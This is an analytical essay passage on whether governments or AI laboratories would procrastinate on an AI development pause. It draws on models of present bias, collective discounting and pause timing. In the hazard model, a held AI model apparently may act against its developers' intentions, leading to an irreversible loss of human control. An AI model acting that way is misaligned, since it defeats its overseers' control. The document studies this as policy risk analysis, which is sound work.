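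The evidence is weakest for endless delay, which requires stable costs and a person who never learns. The pension survey followed employees for only four months, and the two transcription experiments lasted seven weeks. Studies that short can show that people break their plans, but not whether those people will act next year or never.

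## Whether a society can procrastinate

The models and experiments so far concern one person, but a government, a company or a group of them would have to decide on an AI pause. A group may act as if it were present-biased because its members disagree about how much the future matters, or because they are present-biased themselves and vote accordingly. Even without present bias, it may put off a precaution until it is too late, because each delay seems too small to matter. Electoral turnover and rivalry between states are separate causes of delay, since a government may leave the costs to its successor or wait for another country to go first.

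### When patient and impatient people decide together

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a household of two time-consistent people. Constantine's daily δ is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. They choose whichever option has the larger sum of their two valuations.

Suppose Constantine and Patience choose together between 10 units of satisfaction each today and 15 each tomorrow. The 10 is worth 10 to each of them, for a total of 20. The 15 is worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, for a total of 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options move back a day, the 10 is worth 5 + 8 = 13 and the 15 is worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the next day comes, they take the 10 after all. Neither has changed their mind, since Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. But Constantine cares so little about anything two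 days away that Patience's preference decides the plan.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this present bias appears whenever a group maximises a weighted sum of the utilities of members who have the same tastes but different δs. The further ahead the group looks, the closer its discounting comes to that of its most patient member. If the members' δs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group gives a benefit t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic curve.

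A group like this can put off a precaution forever. Suppose two ministers with equal influence consider a sea wall that costs 100 and saves 2 a year. One has a yearly δ of 0.99, values building now at 98 and wants to start at once. The other has a δ of 0.96, values building now at −52 and would rather never build. Building now has a total value of 46. Waiting a year raises the total to 47.1, and waiting 25 years raises it to a maximum of 57.5, because the impatient minister discounts the distant cost much more heavily than the patient one discounts the distant benefit. So they agree to build in 25 years. If they give their views equal weight again every year, the best date is always 25 years away, and they never build.

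Unlike the householder's delay, this one is a compromise with someone who doesn't want the wall at all. If every minister thought the wall worth building, they would all want it now, since time-consistent people gain nothing by waiting when costs and benefits stay the same. A simple majority vote would avoid the delay, because most ministers would want to build either now or never.

The range of precautions at risk of delay is also narrower. The ministers prefer building the wall now to never building it if it saves more than about 1.6 a year, and they build it at once if it saves more than about 2.6. Meeting every day would lower the second figure to about 2.5, whereas daily decisions multiplied the naive householder's threshold by about 280. Disagreement about discounting therefore seems unlikely to delay a precaution with large and obvious benefits.

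### No neutral way to combine preferences

Adding up everyone's valuations is only one way to decide. Jackson and Yariv also prove that any time-consistent ranking that respects unanimous preferences must discount exactly as one member of the group does. If the members all have different discount factors, that member in effect dictates the group's ranking.

The following table adds numbers to one of their examples, which involves three people. Ann cares only about the first period, Ben gives each period half the weight of the one before, and Cat weighs all periods equally.

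| Plan | Benefits in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Value to Ann (δ = 0) | Value to Ben (δ = ½) | Value to Cat (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose Ann and Cat decide without Ben and settle on the average of their δs, which is ½. By that standard plan A is better than plan B, though Ann and Cat both prefer B. If all three vote instead, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so the group could keep replacing one plan with another forever. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces such cycles whenever no majority has the same δ, unless the choice of plans is severely restricted.

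They also tested how people decide on behalf of others, in an experiment they later published as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty participants in Los Angeles chose between payments to a group of three. In one choice, the members would receive either 105, 105 and 80 cents or 32, 144 and 80 cents. The first option represented an early reward and the second a late one, as valued by one member with a δ of 0.2 and another with a δ of 0.9. The third member received the same either way. Delaying both rewards by one period changed the options to 21, 95 and 80 or 6, 130 and 80. The early reward gives the larger total in the first choice (290 cents against 256) and the late reward does in the second (216 against 196), so anyone who maximises the total will look present-biased. More than a third of participants switched from the early reward to the late one.

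Over several such pairs, Jackson and Yariv classed 75 percent of participants as present-biased and only one as time-consistent. However, nobody in the experiment had to wait, because the researchers represented delay by reducing the payments. The result shows that people who try to be fair to others can produce a present-biased pattern without feeling any pull towards the present, but not how often cabinets or parliaments do so.

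In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) object that the theorem assumes each member's influence stays the same from one decision to the next. They show that a group can keep to its plans if each member's influence shrinks over time at that member's own discount rate. In the sea wall example, the patient minister would have about 68 percent of the influence after 25 years, and the two ministers would build on schedule.

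Millner and Heal give the example of twins who inherit a fortune. A planner gives half to patient Bertha and half to impatient Ada, who spends hers much faster. If the planner weighs the sisters equally again ten years later, she will want to take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. Millner and Heal think keeping the weights fixed in this way is often a bad way to treat people who share an asset, but they accept that it may better describe decisions made by successive generations. A parliament seems closer to that case, since impatient members elected in 25 years' time are unlikely to accept less influence because of their predecessors' plan.

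### Present-biased voters

Voters may also be present-biased. Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015), in *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*, study identical voters who fully foresee their own bias and can put savings in accounts they cannot open early. In their model, two candidates who care only about winning offer to hand out borrowed money that taxpayers must repay later.

Suppose each voter has 100 to spend over two years, with a β of 0.9, a δ of 1 and satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of spending. In advance, each wants to spend 50 a year, but when the first year arrives, each would rather spend 52.6 that year and 47.4 the next. They foresee this and lock away 50 until the second year, but in the first year they vote for a candidate who offers to borrow 2.6 per voter. If they also foresee the borrowing, they lock away 52.6 and then vote to borrow about 5.3 each.

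This continues until the government reaches its legal debt limit. If the limit is below 50, the voters still spend as they first intended, but the country has taken on debt for nothing. If the limit is above 52.6, their attempt to restrain themselves fails completely. If the debt itself does damage, for instance through harmful taxes, voters can end up worse off than if nobody could lock money away. Arawatari and Ono (2020), in *Public debt rule breaking by time-inconsistent voters*, extend the model so that governments can break the debt limit at an extra cost, and find that countries with a strong present bias do so.

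Every voter in the original model foresees the whole sequence, but nobody can stop it, because one person's savings have no effect on how much the government later borrows. A pause could fail for a similar reason, though Bisin and colleagues don't consider AI pauses. If companies expect the government to postpone it, each will keep hiring and building data centres for more capable systems. Starting the pause on the agreed date then becomes more expensive, so voters are more likely to support the postponement the companies expected.

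Foresight should be more useful for a single public precaution that needs no private preparation. If identical voters all know how long the next postponement would last, a candidate who promises to act now can win, and the delay is limited as it is for a sophisticated householder. According to Bisin and colleagues, Hwang and Mollerstrom have modelled voters who are present-biased about political reform, and who introduce it gradually and may elect someone more patient to set the agenda.

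It's doubtful whether present bias works on the timescale of politics. Most experiments compare today with a few weeks later, whereas elections are usually years apart. Bisin and colleagues reply that governments also respond to opinion polls, lobbying and fundraising between elections. They cite a survey by Viscusi and Huber in which about 1,000 people chose between costly plans to improve water quality that would start in different years. The answers fitted the β–δ formula. They also mention a model by Karp and Tsur in which hyperbolic discounting makes people put off policies against a climate catastrophe. Answers about hypothetical policies are weak evidence, but choosing between such policies is more like deciding on a pause than transcribing Greek letters is.

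### When no single delay matters

A decision-maker with no present bias can still delay too long. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined someone who wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week, the wearer may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but can never permanently go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each step seems worth taking. At the highest settings, the pain is excruciating, and the wearer would give up all the money to return to zero.

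The self-torturer may have no present bias (β = 1) and may not discount the future at all (δ = 1). The problem is that the self-torturer's preferences are circular: each setting is preferred to the one below it, but zero is preferred to 1,000. Knowing about present bias would therefore not help.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applies the puzzle to environmental damage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). Andreou argues that a group with a single set of aims could ruin itself, even without the conflict of interests that usually explains such damage, in which each polluter gains while others suffer. The group might value both its health and luxuries whose production causes cancer. It could keep producing the luxuries because, in any given month, one more month of them makes no significant difference to anyone's health.

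Governments can reason this way about individual policies. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), the philosopher Luke Elson gives the example of a small rise in British aviation taxes, which might close a regional airport but make a negligible difference to the climate. He recommends choosing a target and keeping to it, even though a slightly higher or lower one would have been just as reasonable.

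Some philosophers deny that the self-torturer's preferences are rational. Arntzenius and McCarthy did so in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), and Budolfson's *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (2024) sets out the argument using the economics of pollution. Each payment is worth less than the one before, because the wearer is already richer, so at some setting the next payment is no longer worth the extra pain. The self-torturer's mistake is to count a tiny amount of extra pain as none. Suppose, for example, that each step adds 1 unit of suffering, the first payment is worth 5 units, and each payment is worth 1 percent less than the last. The wearer should stop at about setting 160, with a net gain of 240. Going on to 1,000 turns this into a net loss of 500.

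This reply works well for AI risk, where each delay adds some probability of harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten years of development without a pause carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the period. One more month without a pause adds a chance of about 1 in 1,100. Nobody would notice the added risk, but a government that weighs it against a month's economic growth has no reason to treat it as zero.

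Budolfson thinks the self-torturer could not identify the right place to stop in advance and might not recognise it on reaching it, but the pain at least increases along the way. A society that keeps developing more dangerous systems may have no comparable warning, because a month with a 1 in 1,100 chance of catastrophe usually looks exactly like a safe one.

### Who believes that the group will act later

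It is unclear what naivety means for a parliament, which has no mind of its own and whose members may expect different things. There is little research on this question, so the answer here extends the individual model and is not an established result.

A group's decisions may rest on a forecast that most of its members don't believe. Suppose a law says that a pause will begin next January. The finance ministry's budget and the regulator's hiring plans assume that it will, but every legislator privately expects another postponement. If the legislators still reject a modest law on testing on the grounds that the pause will soon make it unnecessary, the legislature behaves like a naive agent even though no member is naive. Legislators might keep their doubts private because anyone who questions the date in public sounds like an opponent of the pause.

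A group can also show more foresight than its current members. Voters who see no danger in public debt may still live under a debt limit that an earlier generation wrote into the constitution.

Whether a group procrastinates therefore depends on which forecast it uses when it compares acting now with waiting. A group has an advantage over a person because it keeps written records that outsiders can read. Fedyk's participants saw delay more clearly in other people than in themselves, and an auditor or an opposition party may likewise see a government's delay more clearly than the government does. They can also point out that the government has already moved the date four times.

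Whether anyone acts on that warning depends on who decides. The head of a company can change the outcome by taking it seriously, but a voter has little reason to study the record because a single vote almost never decides an election. New members of a parliament can also sincerely believe that they will succeed where the last parliament failed. This makes it easier to keep changing the forecast, as Sarver's householder did by always expecting to build next year.

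### Whether a society has a long-run view

A delay counts as procrastination only when judged against a long-run view, and a society may not have one. Jackson and Yariv warn against judging policy by the preferences of "a non-existent representative agent" instead of those of actual people. In the sea wall example, the endless delay is a failure to the patient minister but exactly what the impatient one wanted. Andreou points out that even one person might change so much over time that they have no lasting concerns by which to judge their choices. A society changes far more, and Phelps and Pollak treated each generation as a separate decision-maker.

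However, some delays are mistakes by anyone's standard. Suppose voters share the same present bias, and each would rather act today than never. If they would all live to see the benefits of acting, endless delay leaves every one of them worse off, just as it does the householder's successive selves. Similarly, we can see that the self-torturer is worse off at setting 1,000 than at zero without a complete ranking of the settings.

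The available standards are less decisive when people disagree about how much to discount the future. With Millner and Heal's shifting weights, a group has a consistent view, but that view depends on the starting date and each person's initial influence. In *Dynamic Coordination With Network Externalities*, Angeli (2022) judges outcomes with β set to 1 because, he argues, people would choose this rule before knowing who they would be or when they would be born. That is a good argument for ignoring present bias, but his model assumes that everyone has the same ordinary discount rate, so it cannot be used to settle a dispute between the two ministers.

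The objection is therefore strong in the case of an AI pause, because many people think a pause would not be worthwhile at any date. If a pause never happens, its opponents may simply have won. The charge of procrastination is much more convincing against a government that keeps announcing a date and then postponing it.

Even where the charge is fair, present bias does not always make a group worse off. Angeli studies how people choose between an established technology and a new one, such as two keyboard layouts, when each is more useful the more people use it. Those who switch ignore the loss to everyone still using the old layout, so time-consistent people switch too readily. Present-biased people care more about how many others use the old layout today, so they wait for a better alternative. Angeli proves that a small present bias always reduces the range of situations in which people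 make the wrong choice, though a large one can hold back a worthwhile switch. His main results assume that the relative quality of the two technologies hardly changes.

The first country to pause development of more dangerous AI systems would probably make other countries safer. If it ignores that benefit, it will tend to pause too late even without present bias, and present bias would add to the delay.

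## When putting off an AI pause is the right decision

Putting off an AI pause is procrastination only if a government with no present bias would pause sooner. Unlike the storm drain, whose cost and yearly savings never change, a pause has costs and benefits that depend on how capable AI is when the pause begins. A government with no present bias could therefore plan to pause in two years and follow through.

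Several economic models ask what such a government would do. None of them includes present bias, so they show what the long-run view recommends.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk r that everyone dies. When the society switches the AI off, growth stops too, and the survivors go on consuming the same amount forever. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

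r × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. The risk is then as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gained from growth, so the society continues with AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises from 6, and the society stops when v reaches 10. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, as in another standard formula Jones uses, the society stops after 4.5 years, when people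 are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the society never starts. Jones says that both risk figures are invented.

The society in Jones's model is right, by its own standards, to put off stopping AI development. Growth is worth the danger while people are relatively poor, but not once they are rich, and the society still wants to stop when the chosen date arrives. This is a weak argument for delaying an AI pause, though, because Jones assumes that the yearly risk stays the same however advanced the AI becomes. He also assumes that stopping doesn't make later development safer, so his society would never stop temporarily.

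Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends Jones's paper, adds a pause that makes AI safer. The post assumes that AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, and that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without it. A six-month pause before deployment lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if satisfaction levels off slowly, and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. At best, the pause adds 3.27 percent to the value of the future. In other cases, it reduces that value by around 0.4 percent because the growth arrives later.

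Houlden then let the society choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling steadily throughout. In one case it chose 13 years, which cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.27 percent, but in many others the original table showed no pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind that table. The code had produced choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the corrected results include worthwhile pauses in some additional settings. The original table therefore seems to understate the case for pausing. The model allows a pause only before deployment, so it can't be used to compare pausing now with pausing later.

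### Moving fast and pausing late

Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent by the same formula.

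Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either, because safety research makes the launch less dangerous, though about 2.5 percent of the people Bostrom counts die each year in the meantime. In his simplest model, the best time to wait is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m + s)/(m − n)]

where p is the risk of launching today and s is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m (1/40) and n (1/1,400). If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, s is 0.223 and the best wait is 7.3 years. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, 1.7 years is enough. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting saves too few lives to be worthwhile, and the formula recommends launching at once.

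Bostrom then considers when to pause. Before anyone has built AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level general ability, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes that safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months after AGI is built, fast for about another year, and much slower later. In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years between building AGI and fully deploying it. If the decision-maker can also control how soon AGI arrives, it is often best to speed up its development.

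This is the most developed argument for pausing later, and it rests on two separate assumptions. The burst of safety progress is a reason to pause once AGI exists, while the deaths of people now alive are the reason not to pause today as well. Someone who expects the burst but also cares about future generations might want both pauses, since a few years' delay matters little to people who will live centuries from now. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can in theory be right if future people count and the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

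His models also assume that AI can kill everyone only when somebody launches it. They assign no extinction risk to building the system or keeping it unreleased in a laboratory, which makes hurrying towards AGI look safer than it may be. He does allow for a more dangerous world before the launch by doubling the ordinary death rate, and this shortens the best pause a little.

Bostrom also points out that present bias could delay the launch instead of the pause. On launch day, the people in charge might postpone it, then do the same on each new date. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single company or an international body controls the decision.

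### Holding a model and building a stronger one

The economist Li Gan drops the assumption that all the danger comes at launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a leading laboratory from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. It has two sources:

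- *State hazard* is the danger of holding a model. The longer people use it, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.
- *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises and not on how quickly.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both. The hazard in any month is

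(state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Slowing down without learning anything is therefore harmful. The laboratory takes the same steps but spends more months holding each model along the way. During a pause it takes no steps, but it still holds its current model. Whether another month of pause reduces the total danger depends on

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of holding the current model for that month. The comparison assumes that the laboratory later resumes exactly the path it would have taken.

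The main figures in Gan's scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. The group estimates that the rise in AI capability would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It also thinks that a system of outside risk assessment could cut that chance to 40 percent. Gan treats such a system as equivalent to a 12-month pause, and infers that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan also assumes, among other things, that computing power doubles every six months and that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last three months.

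At the start of the journey, the remaining hazard is 1.386, corresponding to the 75 percent chance, and holding the first model adds only 0.002 a month. A month's pause with ordinary safety research therefore lowers the total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 15.9 the reduction is zero, because the current model has become dangerous and little of the journey is left to make safer.

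A pause works much better if the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. A twelve-month pause of this kind at the start removes about 89 percent of the later hazard and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Even this kind of pause increases the danger if it begins after month 16.7.

Gan also works out what happens if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 4.7 percentage points, to roughly 70 percent. Computing power quadruples during the pause, so the laboratory then moves through the dangerous later stages faster and finishes only about five months late. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the laboratory has a more dangerous model by then, and the risk of holding it for a year outweighs the risk avoided by moving faster later.

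The 4.7-point gain depends on the hazard of each step staying the same however fast the laboratory advances. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, an early pause followed by a sprint could increase the risk. Bostrom lists such a sprint among the ways a pause could backfire.

Gan also tests Bostrom's idea that safety research becomes more productive as AI improves. The table gives the results for a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety, with the fall in the chance of catastrophe in percentage points:

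| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Better research tools alone don't justify waiting. Waiting helps noticeably only if much of what researchers learn from early models also stops being useful for later ones, and even then it gains only about 3 points. If the whole process takes 36 months, the gain is about 6 points and the best time to start the pause is month 26.

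A late pause also needs accurate timing. Suppose the government in the last case in the table also requires that the hazard never exceed 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause must then begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, researchers don't learn enough to protect the final models, and if it begins later, the hazard has already passed the limit.

Other forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Scaling all the hazards down doesn't change the best month to start a pause, but it shrinks the benefit. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent and safety research worked equally well, the pause that cuts a 75 percent chance to 15 percent would cut this one to about 1 percent. That reduction may be too small to justify a pause for a government that gives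 heavy weight to lost growth.

The "start" in this model is when AI fully automates software engineering, so Gan's results don't show whether to pause before then. But they do weaken the case for delaying a pause until the most capable systems exist. Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly because Bostrom assumes the laboratory can reach AGI without risking catastrophe on the way.

### How long an agreed pause could last

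A government might also save its pause for later because it can't keep one up for long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreed between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Either could secretly resume development, so each pays for monitoring to catch the other in time to respond. The agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

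Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later could advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after 24 months of pause. As the time to respond shrinks, each country needs more intensive monitoring. With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes for the two countries, the agreement can hold until month 18.9. If both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify, it can hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original agreement to month 31.8, and doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start.

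All these limits are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China. They support treating a pause as scarce and using it when it will do the most good. It is less clear that countries can save a pause for later. Gan finds that if a leader slows down but keeps its lead, the follower still needs less time to catch up later. Two countries that wait several years before signing may therefore have less time to respond to cheating than they would have had at first.

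### "Later, not now"

People who want to pause later rarely argue from models. Grace lists four reasons they commonly give and argues against each. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Michael Dickens, 2026) supports her case. Neither Grace nor her critics have much evidence beyond analogies, so the debate mostly shows what each side assumes.

One reason to wait is that more advanced AI will be more useful for safety research. History partly supports this, since before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked largely on theory. Grace replies that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, because stopping takes time and AI keeps getting more dangerous meanwhile. A commenter adds that to pause at the last safe moment, developers would have to know that the next model would be catastrophic, and that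 nobody understands AI well enough to know this.

Other commenters think Grace exaggerates how slowly a government would act, and they cite recent American restrictions on new models. But a company that can't release a model can still build a stronger one, and an agreement with China would take much longer than a domestic order. Dickens argues that pausing would also become harder once AI reaches human level, because AI would then be extremely valuable and its owners would lose more by stopping.

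The second reason is political. If governments can win support for only a few months of pause, they should save those months for when they matter most. Grace thinks pausing once would make it easier to pause again, because officials would have set up the process and shown that it can work. Some commenters doubt this because Covid-19 lockdowns gave governments practice but also made many people less willing to accept such measures again. The comparison is imperfect, since most people would barely notice a halt to new systems if they could keep using existing ones. Another commenter says that how long a country can pause alone depends on its lead over rivals, not on public patience. That is a better argument for saving the pause, because a government can at least estimate its lead.

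Supporters of waiting also fear a backlash if a pause begins and no danger appears. Bostrom suggests people might decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Grace expects the opposite, because she thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that a successful pause would show people they can influence it. A critic replies that people's feelings are mixed, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years. Another thinks an early pause is about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them, which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

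The fourth reason is that today's models aren't dangerous enough. Grace answers that some already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the next ones will be, and that waiting until everyone is sure would mean starting far too late. Several commenters complain that "pause now" is too vague to judge, though "pause later" is just as vague if nobody says when. A pause now could mean a limit on the size of training runs or a ban on new data centres, and Grace doesn't say what would end it.

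### Reasons that would still hold next year

Someone who wants to pause later should be able to say what they expect to have then that they don't have now. If a reason for waiting will be just as good next year, it may be a reason never to pause, but it can't justify a plan to pause later. Pressure from rivals and the prospect of new evidence are separate reasons for delay, and each needs the same check.

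Better AI for safety research is a real benefit of waiting. But it will also be a reason to wait next year, when even better AI will be on the way. It supports a later pause only if the government names the level of capability at which it will pause. Bostrom names one, the arrival of AGI, though people may disagree about whether it has arrived. In Gan's scenario, a government without such a threshold could easily wait until pausing does more harm than good.

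A government that puts off a pause because today's AI models aren't dangerous will lose that reason once models become dangerous, provided that someone can tell. But their being harmless today isn't something the government gains by waiting. In Gan's model it even favours an early pause, because a pause adds the least danger while the current AI model is still fairly harmless. Pausing for a year at the first AI model adds at most 0.03 to a total hazard of about 1.39.

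Political support is harder to judge, because a government can say every year that it is saving that support for a more important moment. A government saving its lead over a rival, by contrast, can state how many months ahead it is and when it intends to use them. The fear of backlash lasts as long as nothing goes wrong. It would fade after a frightening accident, but a government that waits for one is betting that the accident will be small enough to survive.

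The prospect of cheaper monitoring is easier to justify as a reason for waiting. In Gan's model of a pause agreement, halving the cost of monitoring lets the two countries sustain the agreement for almost 13 months longer. A government could reasonably spend a year developing inspections before it signs, then check whether they have become cheaper.

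## The argument that an AI pause will be put off

A government with no good reason to delay an AI pause may still delay it because of present bias. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. A pause costs something as soon as it starts.
2. Most of its benefits come later.
3. The people who decide are present-biased.
4. They expect to pause later if they don't pause now.
5. Waiting a little longer seems cheap.

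A government in this position is like the householder who never builds the storm drain. Economists do not seem to have published this argument about AI, so the calculations here applying present bias to a pause are only illustrations. They treat the government as a single decision-maker and, unless stated otherwise, use the householder's β of 0.9 and yearly δ of 0.97.

### How much of the cost falls now

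The claim about costs is the weakest part of the argument. The householder pays for the drain in one season, but the main cost of a pause is lost growth, most of which would have come years later. On the first day of a pause, people lose nothing they already have, because they can keep using existing AI.

Suppose AI progress adds 2 percentage points a year to economic growth, and a two-year pause sets that progress back by two years. The economy is then about 1 percent smaller in the first year than it would have been without the pause, 3 percent smaller in the second and 4 percent smaller in every later year. Less than 1 percent of the total loss comes in the first year.

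Let κ (kappa) be the share of the cost that falls in the period when the pause starts. As before, c is the total cost, here after ordinary discounting, and v is the benefit in each later period. If the agent acts now, the share κ counts in full and β reduces the rest. If it waits one period, the whole cost lies in the future and shrinks to βδc. A naive agent therefore acts now only if

v/c ≥ [κ(1 − β) + β(1 − δ)]/(βδ)

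When κ is 1, this is the same threshold as for the drain. The table shows how it changes for a pause that costs 100:

| Share of the cost that is immediate | Benefit per year that makes acting now better than never | Benefit per year at which the naive agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0% | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Endless delay is possible only when the yearly benefit lies between the values in the last two columns. If a quarter of the cost is immediate, that range is about a quarter as wide as for the drain. If none of the cost is immediate, the range disappears, because β reduces the cost and the benefit equally and so no longer affects the choice.

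The length of the decision period also matters much less when the cost is spread out. A householder who could hire builders every month needed far larger savings before acting than one who decided once a year. If the cost of a pause is spread evenly over two years, the naive agent needs a benefit of 8.8 a year with yearly decisions, when half the cost is immediate, and 8.6 with monthly decisions, when only a twenty-fourth is. The two figures are close because a shorter wait gives up less benefit but also postpones less of the cost.

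Slowing down may also set the United States back less than people assume. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country may lose little or no speed overall, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

However, the people who decide on a pause may bear a different cost from the rest of society. A minister has to fight the industry and win over the legislature before the pause starts. κ could be close to 1 for that minister, even though voters would hardly notice the lost growth for years.

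A company's chief executive may be in a similar position, because a share price reflects expected future profits. If investors think a pause will cost the company money in five years, the shares can fall on the day it is announced. One small piece of evidence against this comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training its next model on November 30, 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. But they had been unusually low the week before, and the delay was only about six weeks. Investors might react very differently to a year-long halt.

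### What customers would lose

Gan's calculations, which use the same 18-month scenario as before, give a better idea of when AI users would bear the cost.

In the plan where Gan estimates customers would lose the most service, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then follows its original development path a year late, which by then takes only an eighth of its computing power, and the rest still goes to safety research. Customers get no service for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received over two years, but only 13 percent of what they would have received over five. The five-year loss is smaller because services grow so fast in the scenario that the first two years provide only about 7 percent of the five-year total.

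Even this plan is less like the drain than it looks. By Gan's formula for the value of services, only about a tenth of the loss falls in the first year. If we treat that tenth as κ, a naive government that decides once a year would act if the benefit exceeded about 4.2 percent of the cost. But Gan measures only the value of lost services, not disruption. A hospital that relied on AI would be disrupted on the first day without it, even if that day accounted for little of the five-year loss.

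Cheaper plans spare customers most of this loss. The cheapest plan that Gan finds, using the central estimate of how productive safety research is, has the laboratory study safety for 7.5 months and then serve customers while it resumes development. Customers lose about half the value of the first two years but only 4.1 percent over five years.

A pause can even benefit customers at first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary halt during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers and so keep earning revenue. In Gan's scenario, this would raise customers' share of computing power from 45 to 100 percent, and by Gan's formula the services they receive would immediately be worth 49 percent more. If the pause began at the start of the scenario, customers would still be about 6 percent better off after a year than if development had continued.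 They would lose out later because better models would be delayed.

Such a pause is an immediate-reward task for customers, so present bias would make a government that cared mainly about customers too eager to start it. A gentler version would have a similar effect. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on building more capable AI from 64 to 19 percent and raises the customers' share from 19 to 51 percent.

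But customers' gains do little for safety. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause reduces the 75 percent chance of catastrophe by at most about 12 percentage points if the capability researchers' computing power all goes to customers, compared with about 55 if it goes to safety. Customers also lose nothing on the first day of a pause devoted to safety, because they keep their share of computing power, though their service improves more slowly than it otherwise would have.

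A laboratory can also expand safety research without a complete pause, by taking computing power from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two. Taking it from customers worsens their service immediately, while taking it from capability research delays better models. Taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss if customers would receive less than about 63.5 percent of the computing power once development is finished. Above that share, taking it from customers causes the smaller loss.

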